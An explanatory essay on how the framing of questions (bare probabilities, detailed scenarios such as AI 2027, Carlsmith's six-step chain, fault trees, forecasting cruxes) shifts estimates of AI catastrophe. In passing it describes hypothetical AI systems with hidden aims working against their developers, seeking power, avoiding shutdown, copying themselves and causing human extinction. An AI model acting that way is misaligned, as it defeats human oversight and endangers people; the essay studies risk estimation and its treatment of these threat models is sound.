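# How abstract and concrete questions change estimates of AI catastrophe

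## Abstract questions, concrete scenarios and how an estimate can be judged

An AI catastrophe is a very large harm caused by artificial intelligence. Some researchers use the term to mean human extinction, some the death of a tenth of humanity, and some a permanent loss of human control over the future. No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody can estimate its likelihood by counting past cases. Researchers have instead asked AI scientists, forecasters with good track records and members of the public how likely it is. The answers of AI scientists alone range from 0% to 100%.

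Much of that spread is disagreement about AI, but some of it may come from how the question is asked. Psychologists call obtaining a person's probability estimate elicitation, and they call a change in answers caused by a question's form rather than its content a framing effect. The form at issue here is how abstract or concrete the question is. An abstract question names an outcome in general terms without saying how it would come about. A concrete scenario describes a course of events, with actors, steps or dates, that ends in the outcome.

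### One question in four forms

Suppose a researcher wants to know how likely people think it is that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The question could take any of these forms:

1. A bare probability. What is the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100?
2. A detailed story. In 2034 a company hands its research to an AI system with hidden aims. The system takes over automated laboratories and in 2041 releases an engineered virus that nobody survives. What is the probability of this?
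3. A list of pathways. What is the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 through deliberate misuse, through a race between companies or states, through an accident inside an organisation, through loss of control over an AI system, or in any other way?
4. A chain of conditional steps. What is the probability that AI able to overpower humanity exists by 2100? If it does, what is the probability that someone deploys a version with harmful aims? If someone does, what is the probability that it kills everyone before anybody stops it?

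*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question mentioned no mechanism, and the median answer was 5%. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) instead presents a detailed scenario. It narrates, month by month, how a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that speed up the company's research, until one of them, Agent-4, begins to work against the company. One of the story's two endings is human extinction, and *AI 2027* describes the scenario as "one of many possible futures".

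*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) lists four pathways to catastrophe, taken from an earlier overview of AI risks: malicious use, competitive pressure, organisational failure and loss of control. Kauk asked language models to pick the most likely of the four, and it would be a small change to ask them for a probability for each.

The chain is the work of Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, who broke one argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and put a probability on each, assuming every time that the earlier steps had come true:

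- Capable AI systems that plan and understand power become feasible to build (65%).
- There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
- Building ones that do not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
- Some deployed systems do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
- This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
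- That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplied together, the six come to about 5%. An estimate for one event on the assumption that another happens first is a conditional forecast.

### Four meanings of "concrete"

The other three forms all look more concrete than the bare question, but each differs from it in its own way. "Concrete" can mean at least four things.

Making a question concrete can mean adding details to the event. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for estimating AI risk with the help of insurers, opens with an example from a US government terrorism insurance exercise. Insurers had to estimate their losses from a car bomb in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a given Tuesday, with the street corner, weight of explosive and wind direction all fixed. The detail is useful for estimating losses, since an insurer cannot add up the damage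 without knowing which buildings stand nearby. But it would make the event nearly useless to put a probability on, because a bomb one street away or an hour later would not count.

Making a question more concrete can also mean replacing a general event with a list of the ways it could happen, which psychologists call unpacking. The longer description still refers to the same event.

Concreteness may instead depend on how the respondent is thinking. According to construal level theory, people can think about the same thing in terms of its gist or its particulars, and a researcher can try to shift them from one to the other with a warm-up exercise, without changing the wording of the question.

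Finally, the response scale, the form in which people give their answer, can be more or less concrete. One survey offers an empty box for a percentage, while another offers a scale of odds from one in a billion upwards, marked with familiar events such as dying in a car crash.

Adding detail to a question, listing possible routes to catastrophe and changing the answer scale can push an estimate in different directions. Extra detail makes an event less likely, but a vivid story may make it easier to imagine and so raise the number people give. A list may remind people of routes they had overlooked. It is easier to answer "one in a million" on a scale with many steps below 1% than in a percentage box. So a finding that concreteness raises or lowers estimates means little unless one knows what the researcher changed.

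A difference between two estimates also means little if several things changed at once. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience that answered a question adapted from the one Grace and colleagues used. The audience's median was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% for the AI researchers. But the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, answered more than two years later, picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and read a version with an added remark about AI development going "unimpeded". The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the wording.

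### The "and" rule and the "or" rule

Two rules of probability fix what should happen to an estimate when a researcher makes the event more detailed or splits it up.

Adding a detail to a scenario can lower its probability or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), and since P(B given A) is at most 1, the product is at most P(A). Someone who puts 5% on AI-caused extinction by 2100 cannot consistently put 8% on AI-caused extinction by 2100 through an engineered virus. A plausible mechanism may be a good reason to raise both estimates, but the second still cannot exceed the first. Breaking this rule is a common mistake known as the conjunction fallacy.

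Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of six steps, and the running total falls from 65% to 52%, then to about 21%, 14%, 5.4% and 5.1%. The multiplication is valid only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. The 40% for permanent loss of human power assumes that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, and someone who answered with today's world in mind would probably give too low a figure. Catastrophe could also happen without all six steps, so Carlsmith treats the result as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not quite fit.

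Splitting an event into "or" parts, by contrast, leaves its true probability unchanged. The probabilities of the parts add up to that of the whole if the parts don't overlap and together cover every case. For example, if extinction by 2100 has a 5% chance, the chances of extinction from misuse, racing, accident, loss of control and everything else might be 1%, 0.5%, 0.5%, 2% and 1%.

Adding up the probabilities of different scenarios gives the right total only if the scenarios don't overlap and together cover every case, and both conditions are hard to meet with AI. If a company rushes out a system it cannot control because a rival is close behind, that case belongs under both racing and loss of control, and adding the two counts it twice. Subtracting the overlap corrects this, so 3% for one, 2% for the other and 1% for both together gives a total of 4%. Covering every case is harder still.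 Carpenter and colleagues point out that standard probability theory needs events that are separate and that someone can describe, while many harms from advanced AI may be ones nobody has imagined yet. A list therefore needs an "any other way" item, which may account for much of the risk. Support theory, a psychological account of probability judgment, predicts that people will give a higher total when they see the parts listed, although listing them should not change the total.

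Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, put both rules into one formula. Let C be a civilisation-scale AI catastrophe, E a permanent loss such as extinction, and Q the chance of avoiding E once C has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

If there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, a 70% chance of avoiding permanent loss after one, and a 2% chance of permanent loss without one, the total chance of permanent loss is 10% × 30% + 2% = 5%. An estimate that counts only permanent loss after a catastrophe would leave out the 2%.

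### Stability, coherence and calibration

An estimate can be good or bad in three separate respects.

Stability is how consistently a person or group answers equivalent questions, or the same question asked again. The median in the AI researchers' survey was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, so the group looks stable. Individuals may be less stable. Carlsmith reports that the central estimate from the six steps moves between about 1% and 10% depending on mood and which considerations come to mind.

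Kauk measured stability directly, though in language models rather than people, by asking 241 models the same question five times each. About 54% of the variation in single answers came from lasting differences between models and their settings, and the rest was noise between runs. Averaging the five runs raised that share to 85%. The models' estimates clustered around 10%, far more tightly than those of human experts. This agreement is weak evidence about the risk itself because, as Kauk notes, the answers probably reflect training data that includes published polls of experts.

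Coherence is agreement with the rules of probability. A person who says 4% for extinction by 2050 and 3% for extinction by 2100 is incoherent, because the longer period contains the shorter one. Answers from different people can be incoherent in the same way. Another group in Grace and colleagues' survey gave a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment through human inability to control AI. That is double the 5% median for AI advances of any kind, although loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause those outcomes. Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual need have contradicted themselves, but the two medians cannot both be right.

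A person is calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. If a calibrated person gives each of 200 events a probability of 5%, about 10 should happen. Chance alone would often make it 7 or 13, but 40 would show that the person's 5% means something closer to 20%. Coherent estimates are not necessarily calibrated. Someone who says 90% for extinction by 2100 and 10% for survival is coherent, because the two add up to 100%, but may be very wrong.

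### Why nobody can score an extinction estimate

Checking calibration requires many events, and extinction can happen at most once. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with subject experts and superforecasters, people who had been highly accurate in earlier forecasting contests. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or cut the population below 5,000 by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, according to a summary Hadshar wrote jointly with the institute.

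The forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives to 2100. A common method is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which would give the experts a penalty of 0.0009 and the superforecasters one of about 0.00001. The superforecasters would score slightly better than the experts, and a forecast of 0% would score better than both, even if the true chance had been 3%.

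The stability of both groups' estimates does not help either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with incentives for participants to share their best arguments, did not materially move either group, and their estimates remained roughly eight times apart.

That leaves indirect tests. Researchers can check whether a way of asking gives coherent, stable answers and whether it does well on questions that resolve within months or years. They can also look for nearer events that would be evidence about the distant one, which is the aim of *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments. The 2022 tournament used a version of this,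 called reciprocal scoring, for its long-run questions. Some evidence suggests that people who do well at it are also more accurate over short periods. Whether that extends to 2100 is unknown, and the superforecasters' edge in the tournament came from predicting one another.

### What counts as a catastrophe

An estimate also depends on how the researcher defines catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but have lost any real say over the future. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers but rejects defining existential catastrophe simply as human extinction. Carlsmith defines it broadly as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures still open to humanity.

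The effect on the estimates is large. The table compares the tournament and the researchers' survey with Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a later project in which people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger tried to find out why they disagreed.

| Event | Deadline | Median answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years because of AI | 2100 | AI experts 12%, superforecasters 2.13% | Hadshar |
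| AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% | Hadshar |
| Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | none | AI researchers 5% | Grace and colleagues |
| Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | sceptics 0.12% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Major population decline, very low self-reported well-being or extinction, because of AI | next 1,000 years | sceptics 30%, concerned group 40% | Forecasting Research Institute |

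The experts' estimate for the death of a tenth of humanity is four times their estimate for extinction, and the superforecasters' is more than five times theirs. The sceptics' estimate rises from about one in 800 to nearly one in three when the question covers a wider range of harms and a longer period. These estimates differ because the events are different, so this is not a framing effect. Readers can easily mistake it for one when somebody quotes two figures side by side without their thresholds and dates.

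### Three positions

One view is that concrete scenarios and step-by-step estimates give better numbers, because people who must spell out how a catastrophe would happen notice gaps and routes they could skip when answering a bare question. Defenders of the plain probability question reply that stories and lists change people's estimates without giving them new evidence. A third view is that the answer scale matters more than the description of the event, and that the same person will give very different numbers for the same event depending on whether the form has a percentage box or a row of odds.

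## The case for concrete scenarios and step-by-step estimates

People who prefer concrete questions object to how respondents answer a bare question such as "What is the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100?" They do not claim that a story or a chain of steps contains new evidence about AI. Respondents to the bare question have to choose which routes to extinction to consider, and will probably consider only the few that come to mind in the next minute. Two respondents may picture quite different events, perhaps a war between automated armies and an engineered virus, and the researcher will average their answers without knowing that they differ in this way. A person can also believe both that AI will soon do nearly all work better than people and that the world of 2100 will be much like today's, and nothing in the bare question would lead them to notice the conflict.

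Psychologists have tested the complaint about overlooked routes, though with cars instead of AI.

### What people overlook when a branch is missing

Engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to work out how a system could fail. They put the failure at the top, draw branches below it for the ways it could happen, and divide each branch into more specific causes. Nuclear engineers have used fault trees to estimate the chance of a reactor meltdown, for which, as with AI catastrophe, there were too few past cases to calculate a rate.

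*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a test, published in 1978, of whether people notice that a fault tree is incomplete. College students imagined 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because a car would not start, and estimated how many of the delays came from each kind of fault. One group saw a tree with six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh category for all other problems. Two other groups saw trees missing three of the six branches. The researchers told everyone that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility.

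Students who saw the full tree attributed 19.5% of failures to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to other problems. Students who saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches would have put about 46.8% under "other" if they had noticed the gap, but they put 14% there. The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average.

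| Group and missing branches | People | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" with branches missing | What "other" should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 29 | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 26 | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 16 | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

People moved most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. In the first student group, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%, although nothing about batteries had changed. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students, which seems slightly harsh. The mechanics moved 41% of what they should have moved into "other", while the two student groups moved 16% and 28%. But the study included few mechanics, and all of these figures are far below 100%.

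Because the answers had to add up to 100, this task could not show whether leaving out a branch lowers the estimate of the failure itself. In a second study, people who saw an incomplete tree gave a lower probability that a car would fail to start, whatever the cause, than people who saw the full tree. This result matters more for questions about AI catastrophe, because it suggests that someone who overlooks a route to catastrophe will give too low a total and won't make up for it by adding something for unknown routes.

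Later work supports the explanation that people judge how likely a cause is by how easily it comes to mind. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) found that this was a general threat to likelihood estimates, and that unclear categories made the estimates worse when a cause could belong under more than one heading. In the experiments reported in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they too failed to adjust fully for the missing branches.

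The car experiments support using complete lists, rather than concrete questions in general. The three-branch tree misled people even though it was as concrete as the six-branch one. A survey that names four pathways to AI catastrophe and leaves out a fifth may do the same, even with an "any other way" box at the end. Everyone in the main task answered with a tree, so the results don't show whether a partial list is better or worse than none. Mechanics can list nearly every reason why a car won't start, but nobody can do that for the ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

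If people judge how likely a cause is by how easily it comes to mind, describing an unlikely danger in detail can also make it seem more probable than it is. Slovic and colleagues mention the scientists who first raised the remote risks of recombinant DNA research and soon regretted it, as public discussion moved on to increasingly frightening possibilities.

### A scenario as a forecast

A scenario follows one of the many routes in a fault tree from start to finish. The leading example for AI is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by a team led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The team included Eli Lifland, who ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme at the research organisation RAND, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more readable.

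The team chose a story because they found most claims about the future "frustratingly vague". They said that working out the whole picture made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and sometimes changed their minds about how likely something was. They also thought detail would let other people check the forecast later. An estimate of "5% by 2100" can't be checked in 2026, but the story includes specific predictions for that year: the leading AI company earns $35 billion, AI uses 2.5% of American electricity capacity and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.

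One passage shows how working out a number can expose a problem with a prediction. Suppose AI makes progress in AI algorithms a hundred times faster. The cost of training a model of a given ability, which had been halving every year, would then halve every 3.65 days. But if ordinary research would have run into physical limits and diminishing returns after five to ten years, the faster research would run into them after 18 to 37 days, and the cost would stop falling after five to ten halvings. A hundredfold speed-up therefore doesn't imply endless acceleration, and anyone who predicts such a speed-up also has to estimate where the limits are.

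The team wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025 and then asking what would come next. When they reached an ending, they discarded the draft and started again. Their first finished version ended in catastrophe, and they then wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same starting point. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a developing crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. They also published separate forecasts on computing power, timelines, the speed of AI takeoff, the goals of AI systems and security. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander credited these supplements with turning the scenario from a "cool story" into a contribution to the debate.

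One objection to a detailed scenario is that it almost certainly won't happen as described. If it made only twenty claims, each with an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all twenty were true would be about 1%. A reader who finds the scenario more believable because of its details is committing the conjunction fallacy.

The team accepts the arithmetic. They call forecasting AI an "impossible task", like predicting how a third world war would go, but defend trying because the American military finds it useful to game out a war over Taiwan. When Kokotajlo introduced *AI 2027*, he hoped only that the story would "rhyme with reality". So the team claims that something like the story is fairly likely, and offers the exact sequence as an illustration. This is a reasonable reply, but nobody can say exactly which futures would be similar enough to count, so the story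 gives no probability, and a reader who wants one has to go to the supplements. A review in Inference Magazine recommended reading *AI 2027* both as a forecast and as speculative fiction.

Kokotajlo has some track record with this method. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published a shorter scenario running to 2026. In it he predicted AI models that reason step by step, sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. The team says the scenario also got many things wrong. The correct predictions are encouraging, but without a count of all the scenario's right and wrong claims, they are weak evidence of calibration.

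The date in the title has caused confusion. When the team published, 2027 was their modal (single most likely) year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their medians, the years by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were later. The median can be later than the mode when the possible dates stretch far into the future. For example, a person might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think there is a 70% chance that AGI arrives after 2027.

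Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion, a rapid run of AI systems improving AI, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Others on the team had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and Alexander suggested reading the story as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile for speed. In November 2025 the team explained in a note added to *AI 2027* that they did not know when AGI would arrive and that 2027 had only been their most likely year. They now keep their latest forecasts on a separate page.

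This history shows a weakness of scenarios. A forecaster can change a probability from 30% to 20% in a moment, but a story built around one year is harder to revise, and readers remember the year. The team did publish its uncertainty, though very few people who have heard of the scenario know this. They considered the forecast much better grounded up to the end of 2026, where they could extend existing trends, and thought the steps the story places in 2027 might take up to five times as long or go five times as fast.

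### Six steps to a number

Step-by-step estimation keeps some of a scenario's detail but produces a probability. Carlsmith's estimate is the standard example for AI. His argument starts from the idea that an AI system that can plan and understands how the world works would have reasons to gain power, since money, influence and freedom from being switched off help with almost any goal. If people build many such systems and get the goals slightly wrong, some may end up working against human control.

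Most of what is useful in his six figures from 2021 lies in the reasons he gave for them:

- Capable planning systems become feasible by 2070 (65%). He based this on his own forecast of AI progress and on earlier studies, and invited readers to replace it with theirs.
- There are strong incentives to build them (80%). The remaining 20% is mostly the chance that collections of narrow, specialised systems turn out to do the job as well.
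- Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive (40%). He found this the hardest to judge. Fully controlling a system's goals seemed very difficult to him, but a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and he expected testing to catch many problems first.
- Some of the deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%). This is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He expected smaller accidents to give warning, but was pessimistic about international coordination and thought that careless developers would put pressure on careful ones.
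- The loss of control spreads to nearly all of humanity (40%). There is a very big difference between a trillion dollars of damage and the end of human power, and people would be trying hard to prevent it.
- This amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%). He said that he had not thought about this one very much.

Someone who disagrees with the total of about 5% can point to the step they dispute. For example, someone who expects capable AI well before 2070 will raise the 65%, and someone who trusts governments to react to a disaster will lower the second 40%.

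Small changes to the estimate for each step have a large effect on the total. Adding ten percentage points to every step, with the last capped at 100%, gives 75%, 90%, 50%, 75%, 50% and 100%, and a total of about 13%. Taking ten points off every step gives less than 2%. Few people could say with confidence whether their probability for one of these steps is 40% or 50%, yet uncertainty of that size in every step is enough to produce this range. Carlsmith's low and high estimates for all the steps gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. Adding ten points to each step would produce roughly that increase, though he did not publish new figures for the steps.

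Breaking the question into a chain of steps makes the doubt in an estimate visible but doesn't add to it. A person who answers a bare question with "5%" is presumably just as unsure about incentives, accidents and coordination as someone who estimates each step.

The clearest example of how the steps can help with a disagreement is a review by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies how to keep advanced AI under control. *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* uses Carlsmith's shorter version of the argument, which merges the six steps into three. For each step, the last column of the table shows what Carlsmith's total would become if he accepted Soares's figure for that step alone.

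| Step | Carlsmith | Soares | Carlsmith's total with Soares's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable planning systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 6% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 35% | 95% | 12% |
| Unsafe systems, once deployed, cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 22% |
| All three | about 5% | 77% | |

If asked for one number each, Carlsmith would have said 5% and Soares 77%, which wouldn't have shown why they disagreed. Most of the gap comes from what they expect to happen after somebody deploys an unsafe system, and very little from how soon they expect powerful AI to arrive. Carlsmith expects people to have a good chance of containing the damage, while Soares expects them to have almost none.

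However, the steps did not guarantee that Soares and Carlsmith were judging the same event. Soares wrote that he would use his own idea of which AI systems are worth worrying about instead of adopting Carlsmith's definition, and that this might explain some of the apparent disagreement. Carlsmith thought that the overall outcome, permanent loss of human power by 2070, was less ambiguous than the steps leading to it. This is a problem for the view that concrete questions make people picture the same thing, because every extra step needs its own definition, and people can read each of those differently.

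### The multiple stage fallacy

Soares thought that even 77% was probably too low, partly because he had not allowed for the "multi-stage fallacy". The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the same institute. According to Yudkowsky, people commit the fallacy when they list several stages that must come before an outcome, estimate the probability of each, and multiply the probabilities to get a very small number. They may think they have avoided the conjunction fallacy by doing this.

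His example was an August 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, who named six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance at each, which comes to 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but the prediction-market estimate was 74%.

Yudkowsky blames three mistakes. One is failing to make each probability conditional on the earlier stages. If Trump has already survived four stages, his support is stronger than Silver had supposed, and this should raise his chances in the fifth. Yudkowsky thinks even people who know this rule adjust far too little when they only imagine being surprised. Engineers have made a similar mistake with safety systems. Slovic and colleagues mention the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single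 fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together. If each system had a one in ten chance of failing, an engineer who treated them as independent would put the chance of losing all five at one in 100,000. But once a fire had disabled four of them, the fifth was almost certain to fail too.

People also forget that there may be several ways to reach an outcome, so not every listed stage has to happen. And they avoid probabilities near 100% because these sound overconfident, which distorts the total more as the number of steps grows. If ten steps each deserve 95%, the total is about 60%, but someone who cautiously puts 80% on each will get about 11%.

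The Trump case is weaker evidence than it looks. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for research on controlling AI, concedes that Silver may not have been wrong to give Trump a low chance in advance. With about a 40% chance at each of the first four stages and the markets' 74% for the rest, the total would have been about 2%. If Silver made a mistake, it was in how he divided the doubt among the stages.

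Yudkowsky also criticised the programmer Jeff Kaufman's step-by-step estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were in fact conditional, and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought one route was far more likely than any other. He wanted to see more examples of people using the approach, and whether it had worked well for them, before anyone called it a fallacy. He returned to the subject in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), which describes Yudkowsky's three points as a way to get predictive modelling wrong.

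One reader thought conditioning was still the weak point. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. If this did happen, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large, successful industry, which would make later steps, such as developing the technology for revival, more likely too. Conditioning some thirty probabilities properly is daunting. Another reader, who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used multiple stages all the time and that nobody thought this inaccurate. That is only one person's memory, but it counts against Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way.

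Carlsmith knew of the objection. He agreed that people may find it hard to imagine the earlier steps being true, and that a reluctance to give very high probabilities would lower the estimate from a longer chain. But he argued that shorter arguments can go wrong in the opposite way, because someone who directly estimates an outcome that needs several things to happen may not notice how many. A bias in step-by-step estimates therefore does not show that direct estimates are better.

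He also tried other versions. The three-step version gave about 5%, like the original, and versions that asked about the chance of avoiding catastrophe gave about 95%, which implies the same risk. This agreement is only somewhat reassuring, because he was used to the six steps and was trying to keep his figures consistent. Unrounded, the three-step version gives 4.6% and the six-step version 5.1%. The three-step figure should be at least as high, because any future that meets all six conditions also meets the three. The difference is tiny, and he warned that small differences are noise, but it is the opposite of what the objection implies. A proper test would give separate groups of people chains of different lengths for the same event.

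Breaking an outcome into steps can also raise the estimate of catastrophe. Soares thinks survival needs several things to go right. Suppose it needs five: developers solve the technical problem, the leading companies adopt the solution, nobody else deploys a dangerous system first, governments enforce the rules, and the arrangement lasts. With an 80% chance at each step, the chance of survival is 33% and the chance of catastrophe is 67%. The same 80% makes catastrophe look unlikely when the steps lead to catastrophe instead. So the result depends partly on which outcome a person breaks into steps, and the rules of probability don't determine that choice.

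The dispute is about whether people can supply properly conditional probabilities and whether every step in a given list is necessary, not about the multiplication itself.

### Questions that would change someone's mind

Nobody will know for decades whether most of Carlsmith's steps come true. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for conditional questions that could be answered by 2030. The collaboration between people worried about AI and sceptics ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, with 11 people on each side. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried group consisted of experts recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, and by others in the effective altruism movement, which has long taken AI risk seriously.

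The organisers asked participants to find "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people are alive or the world economy is smaller than $1 trillion a year.

In a typical strong crux, a worried participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance that a certain event happens by 2030 at 20%. If the event happens, the participant's estimate of catastrophe will fall to 6.2%; if it doesn't, the estimate will rise to 29.7%. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, these two estimates must average to the starting figure, as they do here: 20% × 6.2% + 80% × 29.7% = 25%. Otherwise the participant's beliefs would be incoherent, so the format has a built-in check that a bare question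 lacks.

The best crux that both groups shared was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated the effect on a typical pair, one from each side, whose estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart. On average, learning the answer in 2030 would narrow the gap only to about 21.5 points, or by about 5%.

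The gap between the groups also remained after discussion, although the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to policymakers and the public taking notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4, rather than to anything the other side had argued.

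A group worried about AI and a group of sceptics spent weeks discussing the same routes to catastrophe, but their estimates hardly moved closer together. This suggests that concrete questions do not improve estimates simply by making people think of routes they had missed. The detailed questions did show where the groups agreed and disagreed. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

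The sceptics' two answers are consistent, but they need explaining, because it isn't obvious why AI that outthinks people at nearly everything would take centuries to become the main force in the world. Some sceptics replied that physical abilities matter as well as mental ones, and that a long tail of tasks would still need people. The institute listed the gap as something to investigate further. Someone who had seen only the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% could easily have supposed that they did not believe in powerful AI at all.

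The worried participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several stages, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were useful for forecasting and wanted to see real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. A step-by-step estimate like Carlsmith's may therefore not be a neutral method, because people who distrust long arguments could find each of its six steps plausible and still put little weight on the result.

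The collaboration did not measure how the cruxes relate to each other. If METR finds that AI systems seek power, it is probably also more likely that they can write and release new AI systems without help, so a person who learns both should not react as if they were unrelated. McCaslin and colleagues' conditional trees, a sister project at the institute, are designed to account for such links. The method puts the distant outcome at the root and splits it by the answer to a nearer question, then splits each branch again, so that every later probability takes the earlier answers into account. In the example above, the 25% would divide into 6.2% and 29.7%, and a second question would divide each of those. Because the number of branches doubles with each question, ten yes-or-no questions would give 1,024 combinations of answers, far too many for anyone to judge one by one. The results therefore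 depend mostly on which few questions are asked.

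## The case for plain probability questions

Defenders of plain questions accept that people overlook routes to catastrophe, but they think describing the routes does more harm than good, because detail makes an event easier to believe without making it more likely. They consider it safer to ask a short question and have people answer from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past.

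For example, the United States and the Soviet Union established diplomatic relations in November 1933 and did not break them off in any of the next 48 calendar years. One simple rule says that if something has not happened in n years, the chance of it happening the following year is 1/(n + 2), which here gives 1/50, or 2%. The figure is crude, but it depends only on the record, so a good story can't raise it. AI catastrophe has no such record, so the case for the plain question rests mainly on experiments showing how details change people's estimates.

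### Details that make an event seem likelier

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave students a sketch of an imaginary woman called Linda, who is 31, single and outspoken, studied philosophy, and as a student cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear protests. The students then ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable. The great majority ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the first statement can't be more probable than the second. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. When the researchers described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone got the order right. The students who read the sketch seem to have judged how well each statement matched their picture of Linda, and adding "feminist" improved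 the match.

A story about AI catastrophe depends more on cause and effect than on resemblance, and Tversky and Kahneman also tested how causal links affect probability judgments. They told 115 students about Mr F, picked at random from a health survey of men, and asked which was more probable: that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Of these students, 58% wrongly chose the second. In another version the man over 55 was Mr G, who was unrelated to Mr F, and only 29% made the error, since Mr G's age does nothing to explain Mr F's heart attack.

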